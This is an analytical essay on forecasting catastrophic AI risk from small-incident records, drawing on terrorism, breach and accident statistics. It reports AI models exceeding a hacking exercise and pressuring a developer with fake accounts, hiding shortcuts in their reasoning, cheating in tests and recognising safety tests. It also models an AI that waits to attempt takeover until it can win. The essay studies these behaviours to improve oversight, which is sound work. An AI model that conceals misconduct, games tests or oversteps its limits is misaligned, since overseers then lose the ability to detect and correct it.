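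The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Violations per message could have fallen further, because better detection would increase the number found. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the 80% figure is unreliable.

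The few lawsuits that suggest the largest losses are growing are even weaker evidence, because the largest loss on record tends to rise as incidents accumulate, even if the size distribution never changes. With a tail exponent of 1, 3.8 times as many incidents would be expected to make the largest loss about 3.8 times larger. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be about 14 times larger. Neither increase is large enough to explain the difference between one airline customer's refund and tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, but those two cases were chosen to illustrate the trend, and the larger figure is a company's claim in court.

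Both trends could still be real. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found this combination in nuclear accidents, where median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward while the tail of the damage distribution became heavier.

Together, the two trends could make AI more dangerous overall. Suppose incidents per use fell by 80% while the tail exponent dropped from 1 to 0.75. The lower exponent would make each incident ten times as likely to reach 10,000 times the minimum size. Incidents that large would then be twice as common per use and, with 19 times as much use, about 38 times as common in total.

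Insurers also worry about many losses occurring at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of businesses. A record of separate incidents would not show how likely that is, even if it measured each loss perfectly.

### When the next model behaves differently

Even a complete record with a common measure of harm would describe only the AI systems in use when the incidents happened, and companies replace those systems every few months.

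The chatbot case study shows how quickly a record can go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT's default model gave harmful responses in about 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm through July 2025. The share fell to about 20% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August, and to about 8% after an update in October. A forecaster who relied on the record up to July would have overestimated the year-end rate more than sevenfold.

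The size of the improvement is uncertain, because OpenAI measured responses in conversations it considered challenging, and models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer. The next model could also reverse the improvement, and no one could predict that from the last model's record.

A change in training can also affect what observers can count. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and its developer penalizes it in training whenever that reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as cheating on a test of its code. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would record an improvement either way. The second outcome differs from the power-grid simulation, where preventing small blackouts did make them rarer.

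## The case that small and large AI harms come from one process

Even with a complete and current record, researchers could extrapolate from small AI incidents to catastrophes only if large harms came about in the same ways as small ones. Attempts and errors would also have to occur at every scale from ordinary incidents to disasters, and conditions would have to change slowly enough for last year's incidents to remain relevant next year.

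The first two conditions are plausible for many harms. Defrauding one person with a chatbot requires much the same abilities from it as defrauding a thousand. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file could also delete the wrong database. Because a few models serve most businesses, a single flaw can do little harm in one place and great harm in another. It is much less clear that circumstances change slowly enough. The answer may also differ between deliberate misuse, accidents and harms that arise when many systems interact.

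### Terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzes 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2006. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the number of deaths followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.38 (a tail exponent of 1.38), which implies that attacks with at least 120 deaths are about 24 times rarer than attacks with at least 12. The paper concludes that severe attacks don't need a different explanation from minor ones.

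The attack on New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people, nearly six times as many as the next deadliest attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed it and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of at least one that large between 1968 and 2007. The probability was 30% to 35% with a power law, 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a log-normal distribution. The estimate was similar when they used only attacks from before 1998. So a forecaster in 1998 could have known from smaller attacks that one this deadly was a real possibility, though not where or how it would happen. This is good evidence that extrapolation can work for deliberate harm, at least over a factor of six in size.

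Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4% to 12% if deadly attacks fell to 400 a year, 19% to 46% if they stayed at about 2,000, and 64% to 94% if they rose to 10,000. A single decade can hardly test the middle forecast, since neither outcome would have been surprising.

These calculations treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that statisticians who discussed the paper questioned this assumption, and Clauset and Woodard themselves doubt that it holds over long periods.

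When Clauset and colleagues fitted the death tolls of terrorist attacks separately for each two-year period, the tail exponent was about 1 until 1997 and about 1.5 from 1998. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, an exponent of 1 implies that one in 1,000 would kill at least 10,000, compared with one in 32,000 for an exponent of 1.5. The shift may be due to a change in the database rather than in terrorism, because the database began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998. Changes in what AI incident databases include could similarly affect forecasts.

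### Extrapolating to human extinction

One extrapolation of the terrorism power law puts the probability of an attack that kills everyone on Earth at about three in a billion over 50 years. Its author distrusts the result because it reaches more than six orders of magnitude beyond the deadliest attack on record, and power laws in other fields have held over a wide range and then stopped holding. The exponent for terrorism has also changed over time, and future technology could make attacks much easier or much harder.

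The result is very fragile. If attacks as deadly as September 11 were just as frequent but the tail exponent above that size were 1 instead of 1.4, the probability of extinction would be about 400 times higher. An attack that killed everyone would also probably need a weapon that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen. Guns and explosives account for 87% of the attacks that Clauset and colleagues studied, and chemical and biological weapons for only 0.2%. A low estimate from this record therefore offers little reassurance about engineered pandemics.

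### What AI could do to the exponent

Clauset and colleagues suggest a simple model that helps to show how AI might change the exponent. Terrorists can make an attack deadlier by planning for longer, but the authorities then have more time to stop them. Suppose the potential size of an attack grows with planning time t as e^(gt), and the chance that nobody has foiled or abandoned the plan by then is e^(−ft). An attack of size x takes ln(x)/g to plan, so the chance that an attack reaches size x or more is

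e^(−f × ln(x)/g) = x^(−f/g).

This is a power law whose tail exponent is the foiling rate f divided by the growth rate g. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes another candidate model, in which the power law comes from the sizes of terrorist cells as they merge and break up.

In the planning model, AI's effect depends on whether it helps attackers or the authorities more. Suppose the exponent is 1.4 and AI makes attackers' planning 40% more productive, while the authorities foil plots at the same rate. The exponent drops to 1, and an attack that kills at least ten people becomes 100 times as likely to kill a million. If AI also helps the authorities foil plots 40% faster, the exponent doesn't change.

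A record of smaller attacks would reveal such a drop fairly quickly. If the exponent is 1, about 25 attacks above the minimum size would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.2, half the size of the change. So if AI only speeds up the existing kinds of attack, small events remain informative about large ones, as long as forecasters keep refitting the curve.

But Clauset and colleagues assume that the weapon, the target or the attackers' resources limit how large an attack can grow. If AI raised that limit by helping someone make a pathogen, smaller attacks with guns and bombs could continue as before.

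AI could also change which weapons people use. Chemical and biological attacks had a tail exponent of about 0.5 for deaths and injuries combined, compared with about 1.5 for explosives and 1.4 for firearms. With an exponent of 0.5, one in 100 attacks that hurt anyone would hurt at least 10,000 people. The estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and the casualty figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. Clauset and Woodard point out that these attacks have contributed little to the overall risk because they are rare at every size. If AI made them common, the overall tail would become much heavier even if the exponent for each weapon stayed the same.

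### Data breaches

In cybercrime, the exponent has already changed substantially. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured data breaches by the number of personal records lost, found a tail exponent of 0.7, and called it exceptionally stable. But Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

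By contrast, a study described in Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* found that breaches in general were not growing in size. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) offers a likely explanation for the disagreement. The exponent for hacks by outsiders fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, while the exponent for other breaches, such as lost laptops and accidental disclosures, stayed about the same. Analyzing all breaches together can therefore hide the change in hacks, the most dangerous kind.

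At an exponent of 0.65, about one in 400 hacks that expose at least 10,000 records would expose at least 100 million. At 0.35, about one in 25 would. A forecaster who relied on the older hacks would have underestimated the share of very large ones by a factor of about 16.

Estimates of the largest possible breach also went out of date. The 2015 paper put the maximum at about 200 million records and projected that it would grow by half within five years. The data in the 2019 paper include a breach of 3 billion records, about ten times the projected maximum. The original estimate had seemed well supported because several of the largest known breaches were close to it.

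Insurers nevertheless extrapolate from small cyberattacks. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit several organizations. Almost all caused losses below $1 billion, and the paper calls these "cyber kittens". The researchers measured size by the number of victims because they lacked good figures for total losses. They found a density exponent of 1.74 (a tail exponent of 0.74), so events above a given size were 5.5 times as common as events above ten times that size.

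The largest event in the data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large, which might cost $200 billion, would happen about once every 206 years. They conclude that insurers could bear such a loss. But the 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years.

The fit also matches the historical record poorly. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine such events occurred between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues respond that 82% of all losses came before 2005 and that the number of victims is only a rough measure of loss. They may be right that the early years were unusual, but that would mean the risk has changed greatly within three decades. The claims also predate the AI-related security incidents of 2026. If the tail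 exponent fell by 0.3, as it did for hacks, events 100 times the size of MOVEit would become four times as frequent relative to events of MOVEit's size.

For misuse, small events can be good evidence about somewhat larger ones of the same kind. But estimates based on them need constant updating, and can miss new weapons and increases in the maximum possible damage.

### The accident pyramid

The best-known version of the one-process view of accidents predates AI. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid. Many concluded that the ratio was fixed and that preventing minor accidents would prevent a proportional number of deaths.

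Heinrich's original records are no longer available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the ratio. He also applied it to accidents of the same kind. A worker who slips on an oily floor may be unhurt, bruised or killed, so counting slips helps to estimate deaths from slipping. That is a reasonable use of small events, but the same ratio may not hold for a whole factory, where different hazards cause different injuries.

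Evidence from whole industries contradicts a fixed ratio of minor to fatal accidents. In *Accidents and fatal accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when other accidents were less frequent. This may be partly because people report minor accidents less consistently than deaths, but even then the count of minor accidents would be a poor guide to the number of deaths.

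The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how dangerous the mistake can be. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack. The resulting vapor cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its American refineries were managing the risk of fires and explosions adequately.

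Falls and cuts have little to do with faulty level gauges or poorly designed vents. A company can therefore reduce its injury rate with handrails and protective gloves while the risk of an explosion stays the same or grows. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Texas City explosion, found that the same vent system had released flammable vapor several times before and that operators had often overfilled the tower during earlier startups. These small events were relevant to the risk of an explosion, but most of them hurt nobody, so they did not affect the injury rate.

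AI developers face the same problem when they choose what to count. A drop in a chatbot's harmful answers about suicide is good evidence about the risk to people who ask it for help, but little or no evidence about whether an AI agent will break into another company's computers. A harmless escape from a test environment could be much more informative about the risk of a break-in, just as a harmless release of vapor was more informative about the risk of an explosion than a worker's broken wrist was.

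### When machines outpace people

Harms from many interacting systems can change in kind when people can no longer intervene in time. Stock markets went through such a change before today's AI systems existed. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

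The sizes of the slower events were consistent with a power law. The fit broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. They argue that people still had some influence over the slower events, and that the faster ones came from trading programs reacting only to one another. In their model, many programs choose from a small set of strategies, so they often make the same trade at the same time and move the price sharply.

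*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes most such crashes to a type of order that American rules allow traders to execute on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A single large order of this type can use up all the nearby offers and briefly move the price.

If they are right, the crashes are weak evidence for a new "ecology" of machines. Either way, a forecaster relying on records from an older, slower market would have missed an important change in how prices moved. AI agents that trade, negotiate or write software for one another could cause a similar change in other fields. Records from a period when people checked each step would then be poor evidence about what happens after they stop.

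### Forecasting a model's rare outputs

Experiments on language models give the strongest support for learning about large AI risks from small tests. A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who send billions. If none of the thousand produces a harmful answer, the 3/n rule implies only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would still allow millions of failures.

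*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring, in effect, how near each one came to a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses today might get a harmful answer if asked again. The chance of this is called the query's elicitation probability. It may be one in a million for one query and one in a thousand for another, even if neither has yet produced any harm.

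They extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. At high scores, for a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

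Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a constant factor, which is two-thirds in this example. The first two rows come from a test, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Low-risk queries matter as well as the worst one, because small risks add up. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

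Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

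Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% of forecasts across all test sizes. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries. But its average error across all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% accuracy figure cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast.

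They also gave a model different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When none of the tested instructions had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, modestly better than the log-normal method's 18. A model may also behave differently when it can act than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

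All these forecasts assume that the model stays fixed and that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries and that people find new uses for a model. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand queries to billions would mean extrapolating over at least six, though they argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

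Later work has found both successes and failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) divided 7,725 queries into a test set and a simulated release, and found that the test set could be used to reliably forecast the worst query in the release. The task was fairly easy because the release was little more than twice as large as the test set and the queries were paraphrases of only 309 originals, 25 for each.

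Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the simulated release was only eight times as large as the test.

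They show that such errors can arise when users send a rare kind of query after release that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick that makes a model much more likely to misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including the trick, but a release with a million queries would include it about ten times. If the model's responses to ordinary queries carry little information about its responses to the trick, no method of extrapolating from ordinary queries can prevent these errors.

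Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small test and a large simulated release, and train the model to make the forecast from the test more accurate. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they let each query's risk score influence the training only in ways that would lower it. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while ordinary training to reduce risk reduced it less than sixfold. The improvement on toxic prompts was smaller, typically about threefold.

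Developers could therefore make small failures more informative. They can also repeat the tests on each new model before its release, so they don't have to assume it will behave like the last one. But the training set must include the rare kinds of query that matter, and testers must know which behavior to look for.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many possible AI harms have not happened yet and that no one has thought of them. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios while separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. Testers could also use such scenarios to look for a behavior before it has caused any incidents.

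## The case that AI catastrophe lies beyond a threshold

Some researchers expect that the most dangerous behavior of AI systems will not appear during testing, so testers could not find it before it causes incidents. They argue that the record of small harms could stay mild, or even improve, while a slowly changing condition approaches a point after which people cannot regain control.

People who argue that AI catastrophe lies beyond a threshold disagree about which condition has to cross it. Candidates include an AI system's chance of winning a conflict with people, the strength of the feedback when AI speeds up AI research, and how much governments and companies still need human workers and citizens.

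### Systems that wait until they can win

Sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, because they expect punishment if they fail. Support may grow one sailor at a time, but the captain sees an orderly ship until it is too late to stop the mutiny.

A participant in a 2020 online debate about warning shots used this example to argue that even smooth progress in AI might produce no failed attempts to seize control. On this argument, if AI systems become good at deceiving people and judging their chances of success before they are able to take control, the first attempt will probably succeed, because any system that would have failed would have chosen not to try.

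Suppose an AI system wants control. It values success at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and carrying on as before at w, so it makes an attempt once its chance of success, p, exceeds w. If w is 0.9, it makes no attempt while p climbs from 1% to 90%, and its first attempt then has a 90% chance of success. The control parameter here is p. Observers see the same clean record at p = 10% as at p = 80%, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 and the record gives no evidence about which is true.

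The debate began with a claim that advanced AI systems will closely resemble one another, because developers will copy and build on a few successful models. If developers miss deception in one system, the others are probably deceptive too, and they could all act at once. A system that expects to be replaced would also have less reason to act early, because its successor would probably share its goals.

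Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the point more strongly. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would give no warning shots because it would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down in time. Any disaster that serves as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker system. Their claim about superintelligence is nearly true by definition if the AI judges its chances perfectly, so the real dispute is about the weaker systems that come before it.

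### Attempts that come too early

A system may act even when its chances are poor if waiting is worth little to it. Developers retrain and replace models every few months, and a model that expects the next round of training to erase its goals might put w, the value of waiting, at 0.05. It would then act with a one-in-twenty chance of success, and people would almost certainly see it fail.

Systems can also misjudge their chances. Predicting how governments and billions of people would respond to an attack is very hard, and an AI that excels at programming may be poor at politics. If many such systems exist, the most overconfident one acts first. Suppose an attempt needs ten years of preparation, and each system's estimate of that time has a standard deviation of two years. The lowest of ten independent estimates averages about 6.9 years, and the lowest of a thousand about 3.5, so the first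 attempt would come years too early.

That calculation assumes that the systems' errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors. If the systems share 90% of the variance in their estimates, the first of a thousand systems to act does so after about eight years on average. If they share all of it, the thousand systems are no better than one, which is as likely to act too late as too soon. Heterogeneity, which works against system-wide events in Sornette's diagram, would therefore also make early failures more likely.

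One researcher in the 2020 debate who expected warning shots gave rough probabilities for them: 90% for harms comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling from a company it runs, 60% for major damage, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. The researcher was assuming smooth progress, and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. So both sides thought a failed takeover unlikely. They disagreed more about whether smaller misdeeds would make people much more careful.

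Recent models have already misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

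*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI systems will hide all their misconduct until they can win. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because Mythos 5 was apparently trying to complete an exercise, not to gain lasting power. Overreaching to finish a task and concealing a long-term goal may have different causes, so how often one happens need not indicate how often the other does.

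To serve as a warning, an early failure also has to alarm someone. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that people infer that an event is a warning shot rather than observe it directly. A weak system's attempt at manipulation looks incompetent, even funny, like a small child's threat to kill someone. The developer patches it as a minor bug, nothing bad follows, and people get used to such failures. Investigators of industrial accidents often find a series of similar warnings that people had ignored.

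Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson even from a real disaster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI's help, for instance, AI companies might argue that they must quickly build a better AI for defense. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, but AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong inside it.

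These objections are about how people respond to a failed attempt, which is equally strong evidence whether they panic or laugh. But retraining does weaken later evidence, because a misbehavior that disappears may only be hidden. For example, a model may stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them.

Human attackers can leave a misleading record for a different reason. Most cybercriminals want money and gain nothing by destroying the financial system they steal from. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a small minority who do want to destroy it. Suppose one case in a thousand is a successful strike by this minority and costs more than any ordinary attack can. The worst 0.1% of cases then consists entirely of such strikes, whatever the sizes of the ordinary attacks. Past incidents come mostly from attackers who want money, so a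 longer record of them would not correct an estimate of the worst losses. The result assumes that no thief causes a catastrophe by accident.

### What test awareness does to test results

Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognize tests may appear harmless during testing and behave differently after release.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found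 that several Chinese models can also recognize tests and gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60% for this ability.

A model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is being tested, and even if it does, it may not act differently. In the worst case, though, the model always behaves well once the possibility has occurred to it. If it thinks of a test in 96% of episodes, only the other 4% show how it would otherwise act. After 1,000 episodes without misbehavior, the 3/n rule would then give an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, on the rate of misbehavior when the model doesn't think of a test, instead of 0.3%. Getting back to 0.3% would take 25,000 episodes, and no number would be enough if the model suspected a test every time.

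Experimental results differ on how close real models are to this worst case. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment measured agents' behavior. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, still cheated in 53% of attempts, down from 57%. peralice calls this work very tentative, since it took a few days and used a single artificial environment. If the difference is real, testers would have to measure the effect of awareness again for every new model.

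Hsu and Arnesen (2026), at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved the results a lot if the description was correct and worsened them a lot if it was wrong.

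Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. This is reassuring when a model has simply misunderstood a test, but much less so when a model has something to hide, because it would have a strong reason to work out what the testers were looking for.

Anthropic has looked for test awareness inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

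The same gap underlies a disagreement, reported by XenoSpectrum, between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Both explanations predict good results, so repeating the same test cannot distinguish between them, but experiments that change only the model's awareness of the test could.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its failures lose less of their value as evidence than its passes do. A model that is trying to look safe has no reason to fail on purpose, at least if it knows what the test is for. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

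Companies still rely partly on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's models have no severe hidden misalignment. The limitations it lists include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. If either is true, a good record from earlier models would be poor evidence about the next one.

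### When AI speeds up AI research

Another proposed threshold concerns the pace of progress. Better AI software speeds up AI research, which produces better software. Whether this feedback dies down or runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

Let r be the number of times that software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the rate of research. Each doubling then leads to r further doublings, so r works like the branching ratio of a cascade. The time needed for each doubling is

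2^(1/r − 1)

times the time needed for the one before. Doublings come faster and faster if r is above one, and slower and slower if it is below one.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table shows what such values imply if the first doubling takes six months, the supply of computing power does not slow research, and r stays constant.

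| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 15 months |

The range includes both a near standstill and an explosion, and the median is only slightly above the threshold. After adding estimates of the initial speed-up and the limits to software progress, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% probability that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

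AI does not do all the research yet. Let f be the percentage by which research speeds up when software improves by 1%. The threshold is then at fr = 1, so if r is 1.2, f has to reach 0.83. Below the threshold, and with human research effort growing steadily, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of software quality by

1/(1 − fr).

With r at 1.2, the multiplier is 2.5 when f is 0.5 and 10 when f is 0.75. The multiplier has the same formula as the average size of a cascade, and here too the approach to the threshold should be visible as growing amplification.

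A company could therefore get a warning by measuring how much AI speeds up its own research. It would learn little from counting harmful answers or deleted files, because those counts could stay constant while f rose. Anthropic has a threshold for the automation of AI research, which it updated in August 2026, so at least one company already tries to watch something close to the control parameter. However, growth probably takes years to settle at its new rate. If f rose from 0.5 to 0.9 within months, the measured speed-up would lag behind, as warning signals do when a control parameter moves fast.

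Crossing the threshold would also be hard to notice. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 7.1 months when r is 0.8 and 5.3 months when r is 1.2. A few lucky or unlucky discoveries could hide that difference.

The main objection to a runaway is that research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments. If experiments have to wait for scarce chips, adding AI researchers helps little, and f falls as their number grows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labor can replace computing power. In one version of the model it can, but in another, which accounts for the growing scale of experiments on the most advanced models, the two have to grow together. The first result would allow a runaway and the second would make one much less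 likely, but data from four companies are too few to decide between them. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which would relieve some of the shortage.

Diminishing returns are a separate objection. The value of r already reflects how hard new ideas have been to find so far, but it may fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Even a brief runaway could still be large. If r started at 1.2 and dropped below one after five doublings, software would become 32 times better in about two years before progress slowed.

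Faster AI progress makes a catastrophe harder to foresee because incident records become outdated sooner and a system's chance of winning a conflict could rise from negligible to high between one safety test and the next.

### Small harms that accumulate

People could also lose control without any system seizing it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a single decisive event with an accumulation of harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. Each harm is survivable alone, but together they weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

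*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions might stop correcting such harms. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The control parameter is institutions' dependence on people, which can fall through many decisions that each look sensible, such as replacing a department with cheaper software.

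A small earthquake is a sample of the process that produces large ones. In this argument, small AI harms also help cause the large one, so an observer should also track how much damage remains unrepaired. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of damage a year to the institutions that a society depends on, and the society repairs 20% of the outstanding damage each year. The damage settles at 500 units, where annual repairs equal new damage. Then the repair rate drops to 10%, perhaps because courts and newspapers have lost the staff who did the repairing. With new damage still at 100 units a year, the total climbs toward 1,000. If collapse becomes possible at 800, the society reaches that level in about nine years.

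Throughout those nine years, new damage arrives at 100 units a year. The number and sizes of incidents could stay the same, so neither an incident count nor a fitted power law would show any change. The warning would be the unrepaired damage, which no AI incident database records.

The best reply is that gradual change gives people time to notice and respond. Governments already measure wages, employment and tax revenue, and voters complain when these fall. Earlier machines took over most farm work without ending ordinary people's political influence. But those machines left plenty of work that only people could do, and if AI leaves much less, the precedent is weak. People would also be losing the influence they need to respond, so the reply is strongest early on.

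Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues show that there is a threshold, or where it would be. Human influence might decline smoothly and remain recoverable for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how far AI has displaced people in the economy, culture and government. This would be useful whether or not there is a threshold, because it tracks the loss of human influence directly instead of waiting for harms.

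### Can a threshold produce a power law?

If crossing a threshold produced losses that followed a power law, forecasters might be able to learn about the threshold from loss records. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to establish mathematically a link between threshold crossings and power-law losses.

The model has a control parameter α that varies at random around a threshold α_c. Perrier leaves open what it measures, and suggests computing power or the strength of attacks on an AI's safeguards. The loss, Y, is zero below the threshold. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and the loss grows with the distance of that state from the old one. The theorem states that, for large y,

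P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

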